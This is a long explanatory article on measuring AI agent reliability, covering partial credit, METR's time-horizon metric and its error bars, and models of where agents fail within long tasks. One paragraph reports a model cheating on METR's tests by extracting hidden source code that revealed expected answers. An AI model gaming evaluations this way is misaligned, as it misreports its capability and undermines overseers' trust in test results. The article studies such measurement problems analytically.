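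Reliability still needs to be measured separately, despite the objection that capable models will become reliable anyway. The objection holds for nearly perfect agents, since one that succeeds 99% of the time must have a pass^4 of at least 96%. But at an 80% success rate, pass^4 can be as low as 41%, and the agents in the study were still far from perfect.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if nobody checks its work. The low detection rates among Claude Code users suggest that review helps less than one might hope.

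### When partial credit is useful

Partial credit is most useful when agents complete almost no tasks. If two agents both complete none, an all-or-nothing score doesn't show whether one got much further than the other. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark in which agents gather information from the web and organise it, reports three partial scores because full success alone is "too coarse" for such hard tasks. *MacAgentBench* (2026) points out that checkpoints can also show where an agent goes wrong in tasks that involve several applications.

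Partial credit can also greatly reduce the number of runs a test needs. Suppose each task has ten checkpoints, and an agent passes each one independently with a probability of 60%. A new version raises this to 70%. Over 100 tasks, the old version finishes 0.6 on average and the new one 2.8, so the difference could easily be luck. The average share of checkpoints passed rises from 60% to 70%, an increase of nearly five times the standard error of the difference. Detecting the improvement equally clearly from finished tasks alone would take about 15 times as many runs.

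That advantage depends on the checkpoints being fairly independent. If an agent that fails one checkpoint also fails all the others, partial credit provides no more information than all-or-nothing scoring.

Partial credit helps only if progress on the checkpoints brings the agent closer to finishing. Suppose nine of ten checkpoints are routine and the tenth requires something the agent can't do, such as persuading a reluctant colleague to hand over a document. If the agent improves from 70% to 100% on the routine checkpoints, its score rises from 63% to 90%, but it still finishes no tasks. A developer could fairly report this as progress, but it would be a mistake to infer from the trend that the agent will soon do the whole job. Publishing the success rate for each checkpoint would show where the agent gets stuck.

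Using partial credit to estimate saved labour is harder. The points have to reflect working time, and a person has to be able to take over without redoing what the agent did. A person could plausibly do that in the sprint task, because the unfinished issues are in the right place, the right people know about them, and the manager can see that the report is missing. In another task from TheAgentCompany, the agent has to complete a 16-question section of a tax form. If it gets 15 right, it has done almost all of the section, but an accountant who doesn't know which answer is wrong has to check all 16.

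## METR's time horizon

A benchmark's success rate depends on how hard its tasks are. To try to correct for this, METR sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person. For each agent, it publishes a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that METR expects the agent to complete successfully half the time.

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that it was growing exponentially. METR's chart of horizons against release dates soon became famous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, and that it helped inspire calls for a slowdown in AI development from people including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The chart doesn't show how long an AI can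 work alone or how much of a job it can do, though many people read it that way.

### From timed tasks to a curve

Until November 2026, METR used 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that checks whether the result is correct.

METR first times people doing the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two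 hours). For the 29% of tasks without usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate.

METR then runs the agent about six times on each task and records every run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0% as tasks get longer. If $t$ is the human completion time, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

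where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t = h$, the formula gives one half. With $\beta = 1$, the agent succeeds on two-thirds of tasks half as long as its horizon and one-third of tasks twice as long. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the recorded successes and failures most likely. It also reduces the weight of tasks that closely resemble one another, so that nine tasks from one family count as much as three unrelated ones.

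The same curve gives a horizon for any other reliability. Solving for the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability $p$ gives

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the results are:

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 95% | 51 minutes | 24 minutes |
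| 99% | about 10 minutes | about 3 minutes |

A company that can accept only one failure in 100 could therefore give this agent jobs of ten minutes, or perhaps three, even though its headline figure is two working days.

The drop is just as steep for real agents. METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8. If the curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5 would have reached 99% only on tasks that take a person half a minute or less.

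### Neither running time nor a share of work

The hours in a 16-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they can often write code in one go. An agent also doesn't get a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a manager could divide them among 1,000 people. What METR means by a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem.

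Converting the horizon into an autonomy share requires knowing what work the agent gets. Suppose a company gives the agent with the 16-hour horizon and $\beta = 1$ 90 tasks that each take a person half an hour and ten that each take 40 hours. The formula predicts success on 97% of the short tasks and 29% of the long ones. The agent would complete about 90% of the tasks, but those would make up only 35% of the time a person would need for all 100. At a company with only half-hour tasks, the same agent would complete 97%, whether measured by number of tasks or by human working time.

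Doubling the horizon also does not double the degree of automation, according to a note on the measure's limitations by one of its main developers at METR. An agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes longer. If an old agent needed ten interventions of 15 minutes and its successor needs five of 40 minutes, the person's work has risen from 150 minutes to 200. To estimate the labour saved, the developer recommends measuring how much time people spend on prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

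### What sorting by length corrects

The horizon is still a big improvement on a plain success rate. Consider two agents with $\beta = 1$, a stronger one with a horizon of one hour and a weaker one with a horizon of 30 minutes, and two test suites of 100 tasks:

| Human time per task | Stronger agent succeeds | Weaker agent succeeds | Tasks in easy suite | Tasks in hard suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
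| 15 minutes | 80% | 67% | 60 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 33% | 30 | 30 |
| 4 hours | 20% | 11% | 10 | 60 |

The stronger agent completes 65% of the easy suite and 35% of the hard one, while the weaker agent completes 51% and 23%. If the stronger agent's developer reports only the hard suite and the weaker agent's developer reports only the easy one, the weaker agent looks better, at 51% to 35%. A fitted curve would give a horizon of about one hour for the stronger agent and about 30 minutes for the weaker one, whichever suite each developer used.

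This works only if human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for an AI, as it generally is on METR's own tasks. In its announcement of the measure (2025), METR explained that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. But in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark of paid freelance jobs, a job's price, which should roughly follow the hours it takes, did not correlate with success, and the METR developer admits to not knowing why. Nguyen and Fithian cite similar results for tasks that involve understanding video and for a broad range of economically relevant work.

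### Differences between tasks of the same length

Even among software tasks, length alone can be a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was close to one half, but its chance of success varied between tasks. With an even chance on each task, only about 3% of the tasks would have produced the same result across six runs, whereas about two-thirds did.

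GPT-5 always solves some of these tasks and always fails others that are equally long, so the time horizon doesn't help a company decide which tasks to keep for its staff. Perhaps the failures all involve one unfamiliar tool, or a step that needs the agent to look at a screen.

GPT-5 was not unusual. Nguyen and Fithian examined METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that, when a system attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. The standard model, which treats the attempts as independent, predicts about 60%.

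The curve also doesn't show how serious a failure is, since it treats every failed run of a task alike. Nor does it show when the agent went wrong, although some researchers interpret the horizon as a half-life, which assumes that an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task.

### Wide error bars

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval comes from drawing new random samples of METR's own tasks and runs and recalculating the horizon each time, so it shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that there wasn't enough data for reliable conclusions. METR's developer largely agrees, and has no idea whether the true figure is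 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The intervals got wider as agents became too capable for the tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human completion times for those were often only guesses. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

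The time horizon also depends on reasonable choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that when the data were changed so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve gives almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. An agent can therefore improve at easy tasks and get a lower headline figure.

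A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving out those tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

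Some agents also cheat. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs, so METR's reviewers, like Claude Code users, had some trouble telling real successes from apparent ones.

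METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any single horizon. The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even a twofold error in one model's horizon hardly changes how fast horizons have grown over several years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports this. After accounting for uncertainty in the human times, it found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

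ErnestScribbler also found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, since a task that someone failed after five hours probably takes longer than five hours. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Leaving them out makes the agents look weaker, so not all of METR's errors overstate the agents' capability.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could also affect the trend. METR has measured human times for fewer of the long tasks than the short ones, and a colleague of the METR developer has pointed out that consistently wrong estimates for long tasks would distort the measured speed-up in progress in 2025. This is a modest problem for forecasting growth over many years, but an agent's horizon is weak evidence of whether that particular agent can be left with a five-hour job.

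### Clean tasks, messy jobs and other fields

Critics also object that the tasks are too tidy. Real jobs draw on past conversations, familiarity with a project and dealings with other people, and their results often can't be checked automatically. METR accepts all of this, and compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than an employee who knows the code. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work they scored lower when people judged the whole result. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work.

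Training probably widens the gap. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for success as it practises, is easiest to apply when a program can check the answer. The METR developer acknowledges that any automatically graded task can be used for training, and that this makes it hard to build such tests without overestimating performance on real work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to estimate the gap from data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Naam puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours) and 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours).

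This comparison is inexact, because Naam used a general index of AI capability to estimate what METR would have measured for the same models. Employees who know a project also finish its tasks faster than METR's freelancers would, so the same task counts as shorter inside the company. Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain a factor of 30 or 40. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) ran a more direct test by giving six models real work from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two models that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

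Time horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' visual perception was poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A single job can combine several fields, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon for software and a ten-minute horizon for visual tasks might write a program easily and then fail to test its menus.

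METR replies that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, though from different levels. A critic of the chart, commenting at Transformer, a publication about AI, says this agreement proves little because many of the other benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train their models aggressively for all of them. The critic is right that the benchmarks may share errors. But training for a benchmark can also make models better at the work it represents, so the shared trend could be partly real.

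### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

For many jobs, a 50% success rate is far too low. The METR developer writes that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect. METR nevertheless publishes horizons only for 50% and 80% success rates.

The developer estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR had in its whole suite. An agent that fails 1% of the time would fail about three of 300 tasks on average, and would have a 5% chance of failing none. With many fewer tasks, a perfect score would do little to distinguish a true success rate of 99% from one of 97%.

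The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them are broken, even a perfect agent scores 98%, so every agent's 99% horizon is zero.

The formula still gives a 99% horizon, but small changes in the assumed curve affect it greatly. METR tried a version in which no agent's success rate exceeds 99.5%, however easy the task, because real agents occasionally fail trivial ones. For the agent with a 16-hour horizon and $\beta = 1$, that ceiling would lower the published 50% horizon by only about ten minutes, or 1%, but it would halve the 99% horizon, from about ten minutes to five.

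METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and so aren't independent measurements. If every agent had the same slope $\beta$, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two would grow at the same rate regardless of how the agents did on easy tasks.

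Even if METR is right about the rate, agents would reach high reliability much later than 50% reliability. With $\beta = 1$, the 99% horizon is 1/99 as long as the 50% horizon, a gap of 6.6 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% on tasks of a given length about two years after they reached 50%. With $\beta = 0.8$, the delay would be about two and a half years.

### A scale with a flat stretch

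METR's curve treats each tenfold increase in task length as an equal increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 by letting the data determine how difficulty changes with human time. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve $f$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1 - P(\text{success})} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

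Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of agent $j$, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. The researchers use the same $f$ for every agent and require only that it never falls as tasks get longer. A second version of their model also allows for differences between tasks of the same length and for an agent's tendency to repeat its result on a task.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. For an AI, a typical 30-minute task in METR's suite is therefore barely harder than a typical two-minute one. Raising an agent's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

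As an invented example, suppose the difficulty is 1.0 for a three-minute task, 1.2 for a 30-minute task and 3.0 for a five-hour task. An agent with a three-minute horizon needs 0.2 more ability to reach 30 minutes, then another 1.8 to reach five hours. Anyone who expected the second jump to come as quickly as the first would be badly wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian checked that the new curves were not merely fitting noise by repeatedly fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. On average, both versions predicted better than a slightly improved form of METR's method on all 12 measures. The horizons changed most for systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. GPT-4, at about four minutes, is in this range. The leading agents of 2026 have far longer horizons, so the correction matters more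 for the chart's earlier points than for its latest ones.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the agents' abilities $\alpha_j$ instead of their horizons, the chart looked almost identical to METR's, so METR's simpler method may track general ability on these tasks quite well, even where its conversion into minutes is misleading. But they warn that the relationship could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than those METR had tested.

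### The November 2026 update

METR released new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task suite includes much longer tasks than the old one, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Many of the open-ended tasks matter for automating AI research.

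Progress has been very fast on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth per year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, had found a long-run doubling time of 196 days, or less than fourfold growth per year.

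The growth has outpaced forecasts based on the older trend. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours, or about one working week. On the original study's trend, horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If they instead kept doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours, they would pass 167 hours in mid-2027.

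The human completion times have become less certain, however, because most of those in the new suite are estimates. Few people will spend a week or more on a task so that METR can time them. In an earlier analysis, METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. A task listed at 40 hours could therefore easily take 20 hours or 80. Errors in both directions partly cancel out over many tasks, but if experts tend to overestimate long tasks, every recent horizon is too high.

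Agents did much worse on work that needs judgment. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its researchers, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 still reached a grade METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another METR test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

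These results matter for AI research because someone has to decide which experiments are worth running. An agent that can carry out a week-long experiment but can't choose a good one still leaves that decision to a person, and a bad choice wastes more computing time when the agent is faster. The horizon for checkable tasks could double several more times without showing whether the agent had become better at choosing experiments.

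Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on Princeton's reliability tests, welcomed the more open-ended evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them. METR so far has too few of these tasks to fit a reliable trend. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

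## Where failures fall inside a long task

METR's time horizon doesn't show when a failed run went wrong, but anyone supervising an agent needs to know. If the agent is equally likely to make a mistake at any moment, a person should check its work at regular intervals. If it nearly always fails at one hard step, a person could take over that step. If it can't do certain tasks at all, staff should do them from the start.

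Researchers have used success rates on tasks of different lengths to try to work out which of these is true. Their answer changed twice between 2025 and late 2026, and it now seems they can't tell from success rates alone.

### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard, its chance of failing in the next moment if it hasn't failed yet, stays constant throughout a task. Such an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If $h$ is its 50% time horizon, it completes a task that takes a person time $t$ with probability

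$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability that an agent finishes it. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

We would expect this formula if a long task were a chain of small subtasks with the same chance of failure per minute, and if a single failure ruined the whole task. The formula therefore suggests that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the horizon for a success rate $p$ is $h \times \ln p / \ln 0.5$, so the 80% horizon is about a third of $h$ and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by roughly ten.

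Ord compared this model with METR's original data by drawing exponential curves over METR's charts. These curves fitted about as well as METR's own, with one parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in that data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is about a quarter, whereas the model predicts about a third, but noise could explain the difference.

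The constant-hazard model fit people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. The chart also combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

### A hazard that seemed to fall

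Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible model to METR's data. This model, the Weibull distribution, is standard in studies of how long machines or patients survive. It adds a shape parameter $\kappa$:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When $\kappa = 1$, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1 and rises if $\kappa$ is above 1.

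Hamilton's estimates of $\kappa$ were below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer agents had much lower hazards overall, but their $\kappa$ had hardly changed. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that an agent that gets through the start of a task has passed the part where its risk of failure is highest. The table shows how much this would matter for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, with progress measured by how long a person would take to get that far.

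| | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Success on a 32-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Share of failures on a 16-hour task that happen in the first hour | 8% | 25% |

A reviewer who checked the agent's work after an hour could catch three times as many failures with the falling hazard as with the constant one.

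But METR's logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull curve did. The two curves differ mainly at the ends, where there is little data. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and nobody knows which is right.

The forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like a chess player's rating. In a Bradley–Terry model, a contestant of strength $h$ beats one of strength $t$ with probability $h/(h+t)$, which is METR's formula with $\beta = 1$. The model assumes nothing about when during the contest the loser went wrong, so METR's curve need not describe a process in time.

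### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, raised a more basic objection to the Weibull fits. METR's tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, and mixing easy and hard tasks makes the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within every task.

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its half-life is 16 hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones.

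| Human time | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 10% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 5% |

The hourly failure rate in the last column comes from comparing the overall success rate at each length with the rate for tasks an hour shorter. It falls from 27% to 5%, although the true rate is always 50% for a hard task and about 4% for an easy one. It falls because hard tasks make up a third of the completed tasks at one hour and almost none at eight. Someone who saw only the overall success rates might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works, and might stop watching it after the first few hours, which would be a mistake on a hard task.

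Demographers have known about this effect for decades, and Ord described it in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao showed that if METR's slope $\beta$ is below 1, falling, constant and rising hazards within tasks can all produce the same success curve, given a suitable mixture of difficulties. The slope is below 1 when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's is less than a fifth, so its curve is compatible with all three, and more precise measurements of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them.

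A Weibull fit of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard and tasks of mixed difficulty, the fit gave 0.53, well inside the range that had seemed to show agents becoming more reliable as a task goes on. The human figure of 0.37 may be low for the same reason, and also because the people differed in skill.

### What repeated runs add

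Running the same task several times helps separate the task's difficulty from chance. If an agent always solves some tasks and always fails others, its failures are due to the difficulty of those tasks. Chance plays a larger part if the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on every task.

METR's data are closer to the first pattern: Nguyen and Fithian found that all attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found an even clearer split when they ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent succeeded in 68% of runs, solving 77 tasks every time and 28 never. If it had had a 68% chance of solving every task, it would have solved about seven tasks in all eight runs and almost certainly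 solved every task at least once. Nearly three-fifths of its failed runs were on the 28 tasks it never solved. Looking for the step where those runs went wrong may not be useful, because the agent had little chance of success from the start.

Zhao uses this kind of agreement to estimate the shape of the hazard. Let $S(t)$ be the probability that one run of a task of length $t$ succeeds, and $S_2(t)$ the probability that two separate runs both do (pass^2, in the notation used for benchmarks). If tasks differ in difficulty but have the same $\kappa$, and difficulty is unrelated to length, then

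$$S_2(t) = S\left(2^{1/\kappa}\, t\right)$$

The curve for two successes has the same shape as the curve for one, but it falls to each success rate at shorter task lengths. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a four-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on an eight-hour task of the same type. In the two-type example, the agent succeeds twice on 71% of the easy four-hour tasks and 0.4% of the hard ones, or 36% overall, which matches its success rate for a single attempt at eight-hour tasks. If it always solved or always failed each task, two successes would be as likely as one and the curves would coincide. The more often repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, the smaller the shift and the larger $\kappa$.

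In METR's newer data, the curves for GPT-5 differ by a factor of about 1.4, which gives a $\kappa$ of about 2.2. A constant hazard would imply a factor of 2. For nine of the ten leading models, the 95% interval excluded a constant or falling hazard. The opposite result, from largely the same kind of data, had persuaded Ord.

The result is also fragile. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten intervals excluded a constant hazard. Runs launched together may also agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a shared fault in the test software, which would make $\kappa$ look too large. Comparing only runs from different batches avoids most of this problem. This was possible for only five models, and the intervals for three of those still excluded a constant hazard.

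Failures can cluster at one step of a long task even when success on one run doesn't predict success on another. In an early test, Zhao had a model solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which involve moving discs between pegs, over 44 moves. The puzzles differed only in the labels on the discs, and success on one run barely predicted success on another run of the same puzzle. Yet in 68 of the 148 failed runs, the first error was at move 32, where an even spread would have put about three. An average failure rate per move would have hidden this cluster.

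### The same steps inside a longer task

Using any of these estimates to describe what happens during a task also requires assuming that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. That may well be false. A longer programming task may come with a longer specification and a larger body of code, which could make even its first steps harder. A $\kappa$ above 1 could then mean that long tasks are harder from the start, even if the agent becomes no more likely to fail as it works.

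METR's data can't separate these explanations, because each task has only one length. Zhao proved that if lengthening each task would make it harder to complete, there is always a model that satisfies the assumption and predicts exactly the same final results. Testing the assumption requires giving an agent the same task at two lengths and recording whether the agent is still correct at a fixed point.

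Zhao did this in four experiments, writing down the hypotheses and main analyses in advance. Zhao did not register these plans externally, so only Zhao's own records show when they were written. The model starts with a number and, at each step, multiplies it by one given number and adds another. For example, 3 becomes 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. The prompt lists all the multipliers and additions, and the model has to report every intermediate result. A 24-step task is the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, so a program can check the same steps in both.

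Each experiment used 100 new tasks and eight runs per task at each length. Three used Qwen3-8B and the last used gpt-oss-20b, both small open models that reason before answering. The table gives the drop, in percentage points, in the share of runs that got all the shared steps right when those steps were part of the longer task.

| Experiment | Steps in short and long task | Drop | 95% interval |
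|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, same settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Breakdown of causes, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when those were the whole task, and 573 of 800 did when 24 more steps followed. Most of the difference arose late in those first 24 steps. With the recommended settings, runs did equally well on the first six steps of both tasks. On steps 19 to 24, the failure rate among runs that were still correct was 1.8% in the short task and 13.4% in the long one.

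Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. When Zhao kept the request at 24 results but doubled the lists, the share of correct runs fell by 11.5 points, although this added only 144 tokens (pieces of text) to the prompt. Asking for 48 results instead of 24 made little further difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the drop, and asking for more results clearly mattered too. That model gave no readable answer in 69 of its 800 long runs, which Zhao counted as failures. Counting them all as correct would still leave a drop of at least 22.8 points.

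The second half of the long task was worse still. If the risk of error at each step had been constant and unaffected by task length, the pilot's 87% success rate over 24 steps would imply that at least 76% of runs got all 48 steps right. Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% did. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to about that of an ordinary 24-step task.

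Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had already found that accuracy can decline as a model works. Their models kept a running total of numbers from a list. Qwen3-32B, the best model they first tested, was almost perfect on the first step, but after 15 steps fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, 86% of runs would have been. Inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier steps made later mistakes more likely. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. The decline in Zhao's experiments must therefore have at least partly a different cause, because those models did reason, and Zhao measured only how far they got before their first wrong result.

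Neither study shows that a leading agent would lose accuracy in the same way on real work. Zhao's models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and they did arithmetic without tools. But one counterexample shows that the assumption can't be taken for granted. Until someone runs a similar test on realistic tasks, METR's data are no evidence that an agent becomes more or less reliable as it works.

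### Reading failed runs step by step

Failures can be located more directly by reading the record of each failed run and marking where it went wrong. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. Half had made the decisive error by step 7, could no longer recover by about step 12, and showed visible signs of trouble only by about step 16. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* places the typical first fault 18% of the way through a run, based on labels by a language model. In web research, *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports many first errors near the end of failed runs as well as near the beginning.

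These findings support checking early, but they don't establish that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Pooling failures from easy and hard tasks makes it appear to fall, as before, because the hard tasks supply most of the early failures. An agent that goes wrong at step 7 may also spend another 60 steps trying and failing to fix the mistake, which lengthens the run and so makes the error look earlier as a share of it.

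The labels marking the first mistake in a run are also doubtful. Shen and colleagues tested labels that four leading language models had given to 47 failed runs. They restarted the agent from intermediate points, about 330 times per run, and measured how its chance of success changed. At 64 of the 95 marked steps tested, the chance didn't drop at all. A human annotator did only slightly better, with no drop at five of the ten marked steps tested. In some runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the lost chance of success, while in others the loss was spread over several steps. About two-thirds of the models' labels were in runs where the loss was spread out, so such runs were probably more common.

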